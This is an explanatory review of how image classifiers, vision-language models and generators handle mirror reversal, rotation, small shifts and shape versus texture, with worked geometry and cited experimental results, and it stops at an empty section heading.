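# Mirror reversal, rotation and shape preservation in vision models: where they fail and what the failures show

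## What do reflection and rotation keep the same, and what would it mean to learn the rule?

A reflection, or mirror reversal, swaps a shape's left and right or another pair of sides. A rotation turns the shape about a point. Both keep the lengths of its edges and the sizes of its angles the same, but a reflection can produce a shape that no rotation can. For example, the mirror image of a left shoe is a right shoe, and a left shoe can't be turned into a right one by rotating it.

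Most people apply both facts without effort, but computer vision models do so less reliably. An image classifier, which names the object in a picture, can change its answer when someone tilts the photograph. A vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about pictures in words, may put a cup on the wrong side of a plate. An image generator asked to turn an object may produce a slightly different object. Researchers study these failures partly because simple school geometry defines the right answer exactly for every object and every angle. They can therefore ask whether a model has learned that geometry or only regularities in its training images that usually lead to the same answer.

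### The geometry

On a plane with x running to the right and y running up, reflection in the vertical axis sends each point (x, y) to (−x, y), and a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin sends it to (−y, x). Both are rigid transformations, the family of shifts, rotations and reflections that move a shape without changing its lengths or angles.

Take the triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (1, 0), and apply each transformation to it.

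| | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Signed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | √5 | −1 |
| Reflected | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 1 | √5 | +1 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | √5 | −1 |

All three distances survive both transformations. The last column separates them. The signed area of a triangle is

½ [(x_B − x_A)(y_C − y_A) − (x_C − x_A)(y_B − y_A)].

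The size of the signed area is the triangle's ordinary area, and its sign is positive if the path from A to B to C runs anticlockwise and negative if it runs clockwise. For the original triangle, the formula gives ½ (0 × 0 − 1 × 2) = −1. The quarter turn doesn't change this value, but the reflection reverses its sign.

The sign records handedness, also called chirality. A shape has handedness if no rotation within its own space makes it coincide with its mirror image. An isosceles triangle has none, because it has a line of symmetry and its mirror image is the same triangle, perhaps turned. A test of mirror reversal therefore needs figures without a line of symmetry. Handedness also depends on the space the shape can move in. A cardboard triangle with three unequal sides cannot be made to match its reflection by sliding and turning it on a table, but a person can pick it up and turn it over.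 A shoe already fills three dimensions, so there is no extra dimension in which to turn it over.

Reflection and rotation each multiply a point's coordinates by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) uses this to show that distances cannot change. The squared distance between points a and b is a·a − 2a·b + b·b, which contains only dot products, and (Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a·b. A complete table of distances is therefore the same for a shape and its mirror image, so no method can recover from the table which of the two produced it. The two transformations differ in the determinant of Q, the factor by which signed area changes, which is +1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection. The determinant also shows why an upside-down photograph is not a mirrored one, though the two are commonly confused. Flipping a photograph left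 to right and then top to bottom sends (x, y) to (−x, −y), and the two factors of −1 multiply to +1, so the result is a half turn.

This problem already arises in machine learning for chemistry, because many molecules come in mirror-image forms called enantiomers. A network that receives only the distances and angles between atoms cannot distinguish the two forms, and *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) points out that when such a network generates molecules, it produces one form or the other at random. If a property has the value y in one form and −y in the other, the network must predict the same value p for both, so its average squared error over the pair is p² + y², which is at least y². Xie, Wang and Qiu (2026) state this bound in *GSF-χ* and illustrate why it matters with thalidomide, one form of which binds the protein cereblon about ten times as strongly as the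 other.

Image models take in a grid of pixels, which, unlike a table of distances, fully captures the handedness of a flat figure. If a model fails to tell such a figure from its reflection, it has lost or not used information that was in the input.

### When the answer should stay the same and when it should change

Write x for an image, T for a transformation of it and f for the model. The model is invariant to T if

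f(Tx) = f(x),

so that the output stays the same when the input is transformed. It is equivariant to T if

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

so that the output changes in a fixed, predictable way, which T′ describes. T′ need not resemble T. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a network in which turning the image by a quarter, a half or three quarters of a circle makes the internal map of features slide along by a corresponding amount. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016), Cohen and Welling treat invariance as the special case in which T′ does nothing at all.

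A useful vision model needs both properties, and which one applies depends on the question as well as the picture. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-right flip, so the label should not change. If the photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, the flip makes "the cup is left of the plate" false, and a correct model has to exchange "left" for "right". Here T′ swaps the two words. If the question is whether the cup is on the table, T′ leaves the answer unchanged under the same flip.

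A model cannot discard everything that varies under flips and turns and then work out the layout later. Cohen and Welling explain that if the internal features are invariant, later stages cannot determine whether those features are in the right arrangement. A detector that reports an eye without keeping its position cannot help distinguish a face from a jumble of facial parts. Xie and colleagues face a similar demand in their molecular model. Mirroring a molecule reverses the signs of the peaks in a certain light-absorption spectrum but leaves their number and position unchanged. They therefore split the internal signal into a part that reflection leaves unchanged and a part that it reverses, and read each output from the part that behaves the same way under reflection. Ordinary vision models have no such division built in, so they have to learn from examples which answers a flip should change.

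### The models

A convolutional neural network slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across the image and records how well the pixels at each place match. Later layers do the same to the resulting maps. Because the same filter is applied everywhere, shifting the image shifts the map with it, apart from effects at the edges. The same is not true of rotation. Cohen and Welling derive that filtering a rotated image is equivalent to filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the result. A filter that responds to vertical edges will therefore miss them once they are horizontal, unless the network has also learned a rotated copy of that filter. Reflection causes the same problem for an asymmetric filter. Many designers expected that the final answer would at least not depend on position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional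 networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace that expectation to Fukushima's work in the 1980s on the neocognitron, an ancestor of these networks, and find that modern networks do not meet it.

The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and feeds the sequence to a transformer, the type of network that language models use. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets every patch draw information from every other, regardless of their order. The model therefore adds a position code to each vector to mark where the patch lies in the image. In the original design, this code starts with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network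 has to learn all spatial relations between patches "from scratch", including which column lies to the left of which. Mirroring an image that is W patches wide moves the patch in column w (counting from 0) to column W − 1 − w, and also reverses the pixels inside each patch.

A VLM joins a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, to a language model. A small network between them, the projector, converts each patch vector into the format of the language model's word vectors. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this three-part design as typical. A survey, *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders. The language model reads the converted patches with the question, as if they were words. The parts can be trained separately. In *Fitting Vision Adapters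 at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder and the language model stay fixed and only the projector is trained. Information about left and right can thus reach the answer by more than one path. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, distinguish the content of the patches, the encoder's position code, and the numbering and order of the patches inside the language model.

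An image generator works in the other direction, from a description to a picture. Stable Diffusion, the example of a generative architecture in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the text to guide each step. An image editor of this kind also takes an existing picture as input. Ordinary photo software mirrors a picture by moving each pixel to its new column, which automatically preserves the shape. A generative editor generates new pixels instead, so the result can look plausible and still have a table leg of the wrong length, or a turned object where the user asked for a mirrored one.

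### What would count as evidence for the rule

Here, an underlying rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for any object and any amount of the transformation. Checking the sign of the area across matching corners is such a procedure for flat figures. A surface regularity is a pattern in the training data that usually goes with the right answer but is not what makes it right. For example, a model that has to tell whether a photograph is mirrored could do well on street scenes by detecting backwards lettering on shop signs, but it would fail on forest scenes if it relied on lettering alone, because they have none.

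The most basic evidence that a model has learned the rule is success on a paired flip test, which asks the same question about an image and its mirror image and counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. On left-right questions, a model that always answers "left" gets exactly half of the single images right and none of the pairs. A model that cannot tell an image from its mirror image scores the same, because it gives both the same answer when the correct answers are opposite. Random guessing also gets half of the single images right, but a quarter of the pairs. In general, if a model answers a share a of the single images correctly, and a is at least one half, its score on pairs can lie anywhere from 2a − 1 to a. A model with 80% accuracy on single images could therefore get 60% of pairs right if each error falls in a different pair, or 80% if both answers are wrong in every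 failed pair.

Tests on pairs of familiar pictures cannot show whether a model has learned the rule. Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance to shifts, and the distinction also applies to flips and turns. A fully invariant system treats any pattern and its shifted copy alike, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training images, as happens when a classifier has been trained on many shifted copies of each example. The two behave identically on familiar material, so only tests on unfamiliar objects and angles can distinguish them, such as invented shapes with no names or a turn of 37 degrees after training on quarter turns. A model that has stored what mugs look like from many sides should fail these tests, but one that compares the arrangement of parts should pass.

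The remaining evidence is a correct statement of the rule the model used. A language model has been trained on many definitions of reflection and can recite one while answering on some other basis, so a recited definition is weak evidence by itself. It counts when the stated rule predicts the model's answers on new cases, including its mistakes. Failure to state a rule is weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned one, since many people recognise a mirrored letter at once but could not explain how.

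A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a model has learned the rule, partly because some of the correct answers may not depend on the image. The wording of a question about a kitchen photograph, for example, can make one answer more likely before anyone looks at the picture. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* measures this effect with a "blind" control, which gives the same model the same text without the image, and reports the difference alongside the accuracy. If a model scored 70% with images and 60% without, the images would have added 10 points. An average over easy and hard angles, or over common and odd objects, can also hide the drop in accuracy that would reveal that the model relies on a surface regularity.

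Low scores need equally careful interpretation. A model that understands reflection may still give the wrong side because it failed to locate the cup, or because it answered for the viewer's left when the question meant the left hand of a person facing the camera.

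## Why can a small shift or turn change what an image classifier sees?

Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right can change a convolutional network's answer, though a person would not notice the move. The belief that such shifts have no effect faded slowly. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, quote a 2020 paper that still called the design "hard-wired for some translation-invariance". They trace the belief partly to a confusion of equivariance with invariance. The network's internal map shifts with the image (equivariance), but that alone does not keep the answer the same (invariance).

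If a network's feature maps shift along with the picture, the network can keep its answer unchanged by adding up each map over all its positions, since the total is the same wherever the pattern lies. Azulay and Weiss prove that a network built this way gives the same answer for any picture and its shifted copy, even if the picture is unlike anything in the training data. The proof requires every layer to compute an output at every pixel, but most practical networks skip some pixels.

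### What subsampling throws away

Convolutional networks usually shrink their feature maps as they process an image, for example by keeping only every second value in each row and column. This is called subsampling, and the step size is called the stride. The purpose is to reduce computation, since a stride of 2 in both directions leaves the next layer with a quarter as many positions to process.

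*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the loss with a row of eight pixels that wraps round, so the last pixel's neighbour is the first. A max-pooling layer with a stride of 2 takes the larger value in each pair of neighbouring pixels, then keeps every second result.

| | Original | Shifted one pixel left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
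| Larger of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

The shift causes no problem up to the second line, because the shifted input gives the same values one place further left. Subsampling then keeps one half of those values for the original and the other half for the shifted copy, and the two halves differ. The next layer receives an alternating pattern in one case and a flat one in the other, so the values no longer add up to the same total. Engineers call this aliasing. It can also make wheels in films appear to spin backwards, because the camera takes too few frames to record the motion.

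A two-pixel shift avoids this problem because it moves the subsampled row by exactly one place. A single stride-2 layer is therefore consistent for even shifts, and each further stride-2 layer doubles the period. Zhang observed this doubling in VGG, a convolutional network with five such layers and a period of 2⁵ = 32 pixels. A network with a total stride of 32 is exactly consistent for one in 32 × 32 = 1,024 two-dimensional shifts, since both the horizontal and vertical shifts must be multiples of 32. Azulay and Weiss give a subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, which lowers the share to one in 3,600.

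For all other shifts, whether the answer changes depends largely on how alike neighbouring pixels are, as Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) show in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*. With a stride of 2, the row 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2 becomes 2 3 1 2 both before and after a one-pixel shift. Subsampling can even help, because many networks end in layers with separate weights for each position, and a stride of 4 reduces a four-pixel movement of the input to a one-pixel movement of the map. Mouton and colleagues compared network outputs before and after shifts of up to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. With 5 × 5 pooling windows, the average similarity rose from 0.62 without subsampling to 0.79 with a factor of 8 (1 would mean outputs in the same proportions). With 2 × 2 windows, it fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

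### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-made networks on pairs of images that differed by a single pixel of position or size. They made the pairs from 1,000 photographs in ImageNet, the standard training set of the time, which contains labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. In one procedure they cut a random square out of the photograph, then cut it again one pixel further along the diagonal. The top answer changed in 5% to 14% of cases for VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. In another they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, and the answer changed in 11% to 29% of cases. They fixed the shift in advance rather than searching for one that would change the answer, and a person could not see the difference between the two images.

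The instability grows with depth, as the subsampling account predicts. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on features from the early layers of the same networks, a one-pixel shift changed their prediction less than 5% of the time.

Zhang's fix is to blur the values before discarding any. If each value in the second line of the table becomes half itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, subsampling gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original and 0.75 four times for the shifted copy. The two rows are now closer, and both add up to 3. Zhang retrained standard networks with this change. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with the strongest blur gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, although blurring removes information. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies, the same strongest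 blur increased agreement more, from 88.1% to 96.3%.

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that Zhang's blur does not make the subsampling step strictly equivariant, and proves that its own replacement does. But a network also contains nonlinear steps, which treat large and small values differently and can break the equivariance again. Suppose the next layer discards everything below 0.8. The original row keeps its two 1s and the shifted row keeps nothing. Azulay and Weiss construct a similar example in which even an ideal blur does not prevent the problem. In their tests on shrunken photographs, networks with blurring still changed their answer about 15% of the time. Removing subsampling altogether does work. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network without it that was exactly invariant and about as accurate as its counterpart, at roughly 80%, but this approach requires too much computation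 for larger images.

### Photographers' habits and learned invariance

Azulay and Weiss argue that the usual training on randomly placed crops of photographs does not give a network the stability its architecture lacks, because the photographs are framed too similarly. They marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier category and found that almost every picture is a centred close-up of the face. Since training penalises a network only for mistakes on the training pictures, the network can reach zero training error by being stable for centred close-ups, without learning to treat a small terrier at the edge of a field in the same way.

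They tested this explanation by measuring how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though every image came from the same cropping procedure as the training data. Zhang's blurred networks showed the same pattern, with answers changing up to 20% of the time for unusual photographs.

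Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, objects that Azulay and Weiss padded and resized their test images while the networks had trained on ordinary ones, so the measurements mix the effect of a shift with the effect of an unfamiliar kind of picture. This is a fair criticism of the figures for shrunken photographs, but it applies less to the comparison of typical and untypical photographs, which used ordinary crops. That comparison is open to a different doubt, because networks tend to be less confident about untypical pictures, so a smaller disturbance can change the answer. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence also predicted instability, though apparently less well than resemblance to the training set did.

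Gunasekar trained and tested on pictures with the same padding. Without shifted copies in training, all the architectures lost some accuracy when the test pictures moved, including a convolutional network with Zhang's blur. Training with random crops that moved the picture by up to 4 pixels made them all more robust to shifts of up to 8 pixels, and in some cases crops of 1 or 2 pixels were enough. The robustness therefore extended beyond the shifts used in training, at least for pictures from the same collection. With a more elaborate set of altered training pictures, a vision transformer and a network with no convolutions became competitive with the convolutional ones.

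Biscione and Bowers found that tolerance to shifts, once learned, can extend to new kinds of object. They trained networks to classify small pictures at the left edge of a black canvas, then moved the same pictures elsewhere. Most networks with no earlier training failed when the pictures moved a short distance. Networks first trained on ImageNet did better in every case, even though the test pictures were things like handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing. Training first on simpler pictures scattered across the canvas often worked too, provided they were not much simpler than the later ones.

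This learned invariance was not permanent. One network could name rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, but after further training on the same objects in a single place, its accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the network had learned to ignore the areas that were always empty during the further training.

These results are compatible with the one-pixel failures because the tests measure different things. Biscione and Bowers test whether a network still names a simple object correctly after a large shift, while Azulay and Weiss test whether its answer for a complicated photograph stays the same after a tiny shift. Together, the results indicate that suitable data can teach a convolutional network a fairly general tolerance to changes in position, but not the exact invariance that researchers had attributed to the design.

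### Small turns as attacks

An ordinary convolutional network lacks even the partial guarantee for rotation that it has for shifts. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy classifiers lost under rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. In their strongest attack, they tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal positions and 5 vertical positions, which gave 775 versions of each image, and counted the classifier as correct only if it got all of them right.

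| Accuracy of a standard classifier | Original image | Random turn and shift | Worst turn alone | Worst turn and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 94% | 71% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 25% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 45% | 31% |

The last column shows worst-case accuracy, not the accuracy to expect from a camera knocked askew. The random column is closer to that. It shows a 13-point loss on ImageNet, which is still a lot for changes that leave the subject obvious to a person. The attack also needed little searching, since picking the worst of just ten random versions of each image brought ImageNet accuracy down to 48%.

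The loss of a picture's corners when it is turned does not seem to explain the classifiers' failures. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained networks on such images, but accuracy on ImageNet fell even further, to 47% for random changes and 15% for the worst-case changes. They also found that the angles at which a classifier fails do not form one continuous range, and that it can fail at one angle and recover at a larger one. This suggests that a picture does not simply become more difficult the further it turns, and the pattern resembles the erratic response to one-pixel shifts. Training on randomly turned and shifted copies raised worst-case accuracy to 96% on MNIST, but only to 33% on ImageNet.

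### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning a photograph moves its pixels but keeps the same view of the object. Turning the object itself in depth brings new surfaces into view and hides others, so a classifier also needs information about how the object looks from other sides.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights. Inception-v3, a leading classifier of the period, named 83% of them correctly from ordinary viewpoints. When the models were rendered at random orientations and positions, the median accuracy per object fell to 3%. Some of that drop is due to objects appearing smaller, since some of the random positions were far from the camera and the correct answers clustered near it. In a second test, which is more informative about rotation, they started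 from poses in which the classifier had named the object correctly and found errors after turns of as little as 8 to 10 degrees.

Two other networks trained on ImageNet misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. This overlap does not show that the shared training photographs caused the failures, because any two networks that fail on nearly every random pose will share nearly all their failures. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different data, failed on 75.5% of the same poses.

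Tests with rendered objects on plain backgrounds don't show how well classifiers handle real photographs, so Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet. It contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and shows objects from more varied viewpoints and angles. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), they found that leading recognition models scored 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

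Unusual poses explain only part of that drop, though people sometimes attribute all of it to them. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that Barbu and colleagues ran the classifiers on whole scenes containing several objects instead of cropping each image to the object in question. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that the classifiers had been trained on less cluttered pictures, but still calls the collection a good test of models in realistic conditions.

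In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) separated the effect of pose from that of clutter by rendering 17 objects through a full turn about each of three axes, against controlled backgrounds. Across the 38 networks they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points compared with upright views. Vision transformers as a group did no better than convolutional networks, and the training method made little difference. The amount of training data mattered. The best network, trained on 300 million images, lost 14.5 points, and the worst lost 45.5.

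Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by 90 degrees. For turns about a vertical axis, geometry may be part of the reason. From far enough away, an object's outline from directly behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front, but its outline from the side can be very different. In one error at 90 degrees, the best network labelled a tank as a shield.

Abbas and Deny also combined rotations about all three axes with changes of size. The probability of a correct answer was close to the product of the probabilities for each change alone. A network that is right 80% of the time for resized objects and 70% for rotated ones would be right about 56% of the time for objects that are both resized and rotated. If this holds generally, a network that handles each change well on its own can still fail often when several occur together, as when a car rolls over in the distance.

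CLIP, a popular family of vision encoders trained on captioned pictures, also has this weakness. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered a large set of 3D objects, each in 12 random orientations. CLIP models recognised many objects from at least one of the 12 views, but their average accuracy across views was much lower. The paper attributes this gap to overfitting to standard views.

Whole VLMs gave more mixed results. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 51 objects, upright and turned. The models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

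| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the turned objects. The test is somewhat biased against the vision networks, because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the turned views because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the views that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80%. The VLMs also had an advantage in that they received both names with the picture and could in principle check each name against it, while the vision networks classified the picture first and their scores for the two names were compared afterwards.

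Even so, the gap between Gemini and the others is too large to dismiss, and it shows that models of this kind do not inevitably fail on turned objects. Because the objects were familiar, we can't tell whether Gemini's success came from a more general ability to recognize shape or from training on more unusual views. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them, so current models may not share the others' failures or Gemini's success.

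### How much do rare poses matter?

The evidence partly supports the view that these failures have little effect on the photographs people actually take. Azulay and Weiss found almost no instability for typical photographs. Abbas and Deny tested their networks on frames from videos that people had filmed while walking round everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs.

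But those videos contain few extreme views, because someone walking round a chair doesn't usually see it from below. More generally, when people photograph objects in the same usual ways for the test as for the training data, the test can hardly detect failures on views that are rare or missing in both. If one photograph in a hundred shows an unusual pose and accuracy on those photographs is 30 points lower, the overall score falls by 0.3 points, which is easy to overlook.

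Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. It probably is for sorting holiday pictures, and Azulay and Weiss concede that enforcing invariance for every possible image could lower accuracy on collections where photographers strongly favour certain framings. But a car or a rescue robot sees scenes that no photographer has framed, and a rare view may be the one that matters most. Alcorn and colleagues cite an overturned school bus, and mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, possibly because the view was unusual.

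The reply is even weaker as a defence of what the classifiers have learned, because a classifier that had learned to recognise a bus by its geometry should do no worse on rare poses that still show the bus's shape clearly.

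## Do vision models recognise an object by its overall shape?

A model can detect that an object's shape has changed only if its internal features record that shape. High accuracy on photographs is weak evidence that they do, because the surface is often enough to identify the object. Spotted fur, for example, suggests a leopard whatever the outline. Since 2017, researchers have therefore made pictures that separate an object's shape from its surface. Discussions of the results often confuse the claim that networks prefer texture, meaning that their answers follow the surface pattern when it conflicts with the outline, with the claim that networks have no representation of how an object's parts are arranged. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a network could represent the arrangement and still base its answer on texture.

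### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the preference for shape or texture with cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to produce 1,280 images in 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

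The result is a ratio,

shape preference = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Networks trained on ImageNet probably favour texture over shape partly because ImageNet doesn't require much more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNets, networks whose features each cover only a small window of the picture. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet has the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. To stop texture from indicating the category, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The BagNet reached only 10.0% on this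 version, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 22% to 81%, so the architecture can learn to favour shape.

### Silhouettes and rearranged parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, made the stronger claim about arrangement. They first tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with most of the surface information removed. Neither network ranked the correct label first for any of 40 outline drawings, and VGG-19 ranked it in the top five for only two. "Envelope" appeared in the top five for 19 of the drawings, possibly because an envelope is also white with thin black lines.

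VGG-19 did better on solid black silhouettes. The right label was in its top five guesses for 20 of 40, so it must have used some information about the contour. But changing only the colours reduced the count to 7 for white on black and 9 for red on white. For example, its guesses for a red cannon included "fire engine".

Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and altered each in two ways to find out what kind of contour information the network used. In one version they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall form. In the other they kept the overall form but made the contour saw-toothed.

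| | Parts rearranged | Jagged edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (right label in top five) | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People (one-second view) | 23% | 92% |

The network misclassified only one of the rearranged objects, a shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt". Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks detect local pieces of contour but have no access to the overall shape.

Six pictures and one network are weak evidence for that conclusion. The jagged edge also added misleading detail, which may have outweighed whatever VGG-19 had registered of the overall shape, since the network often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles. The rearranged objects are better evidence, but even there the network gave the right label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the object was intact. That difference could have come from the few local features that the cutting disturbed.

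### Filtering the picture's frequencies

The phrase "surface statistical regularities" comes from an earlier experiment in Jo and Bengio's *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), which did not mention shape. They reasoned that training and test photographs share many of these regularities, so ordinary test scores cannot show whether a network depends on them. To find out, they needed pictures with the same recognisable content but different statistics.

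Any picture can be written as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves, which change slowly across the picture, form the broad light and dark areas, and high-frequency waves add sharp edges and fine grain. Jo and Bengio computed these waves for each picture, set some of them to zero and converted the rest back into pixels. For the 32-pixel-wide pictures in CIFAR-10, a low-frequency filter kept only the 37% or so of waves with the lowest frequencies. A random filter deleted each wave with a probability of 10%, and it deleted the same waves from every picture. They then trained a 200-layer network on one version of the pictures and tested it on all the versions.

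| Error on CIFAR-10, by training set | Original test | Low-frequency test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

In the middle column, a network trained on low-frequency pictures misclassifies only 7.1% of them, so they contain enough information for the task. A network trained on the originals misclassifies 23.4% of the same low-frequency pictures, which means it had learned to depend on fine detail it didn't need. More layers hardly helped, since a 92-layer network had a similar gap.

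Training on all three versions nearly closed the gaps. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any higher-level concept. They suspected that another filter would open a new gap, but did not test this. They also judged by eye that people could still recognise the filtered pictures. The experiment can't separate the effects of texture and outline, because the low-frequency filter blurs both. It shows that the network depends on the statistics of its training pictures, which is a broader problem than a preference for texture.

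### Do networks really prefer texture?

Several later experiments suggest that cue-conflict images exaggerate the preference for texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the elephant skin fills the whole picture while the cat fills only part of it. They also note that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from around the object without changing the networks. Shape preference rose across the 86 networks they tested, and in ordinary networks it rose about as much as it does after training on repainted pictures.

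The ratio ignores how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Recognition rates can be low in practice. When networks trained on ImageNet could answer with any label, not just the 16 categories, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. People had more trouble with the textures. In a study with 88 participants, agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from which cue each could recognise.

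Kim and colleagues replaced the mixtures with clean images of shapes, such as hourglasses, and of textures, such as brain coral. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right label, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and 1/100 for hundredth. Dividing the texture score by the sum of the two scores gave ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new figure shows that the network recognises clear shapes and clear textures about equally well. Unlike the older figure, it doesn't show which the network would favour if the two conflicted.

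Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs, so that no cues conflicted, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% after a filter smoothed away texture while preserving strong edges. This is evidence against heavy reliance on texture, but the figure probably overstates how well the network does without it. Their own measurements show that a filter with nearly the same settings leaves about half of the fine variation in place, and they chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them.

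The older networks do prefer texture on the original cue-conflict images, but this doesn't show that they depend mainly on texture in everyday photographs. Some newer encoders lean towards shape. On the clean images, Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant shape preference in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions. On the original cue-conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP versions showed this preference.

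### Do networks represent how the parts are arranged?

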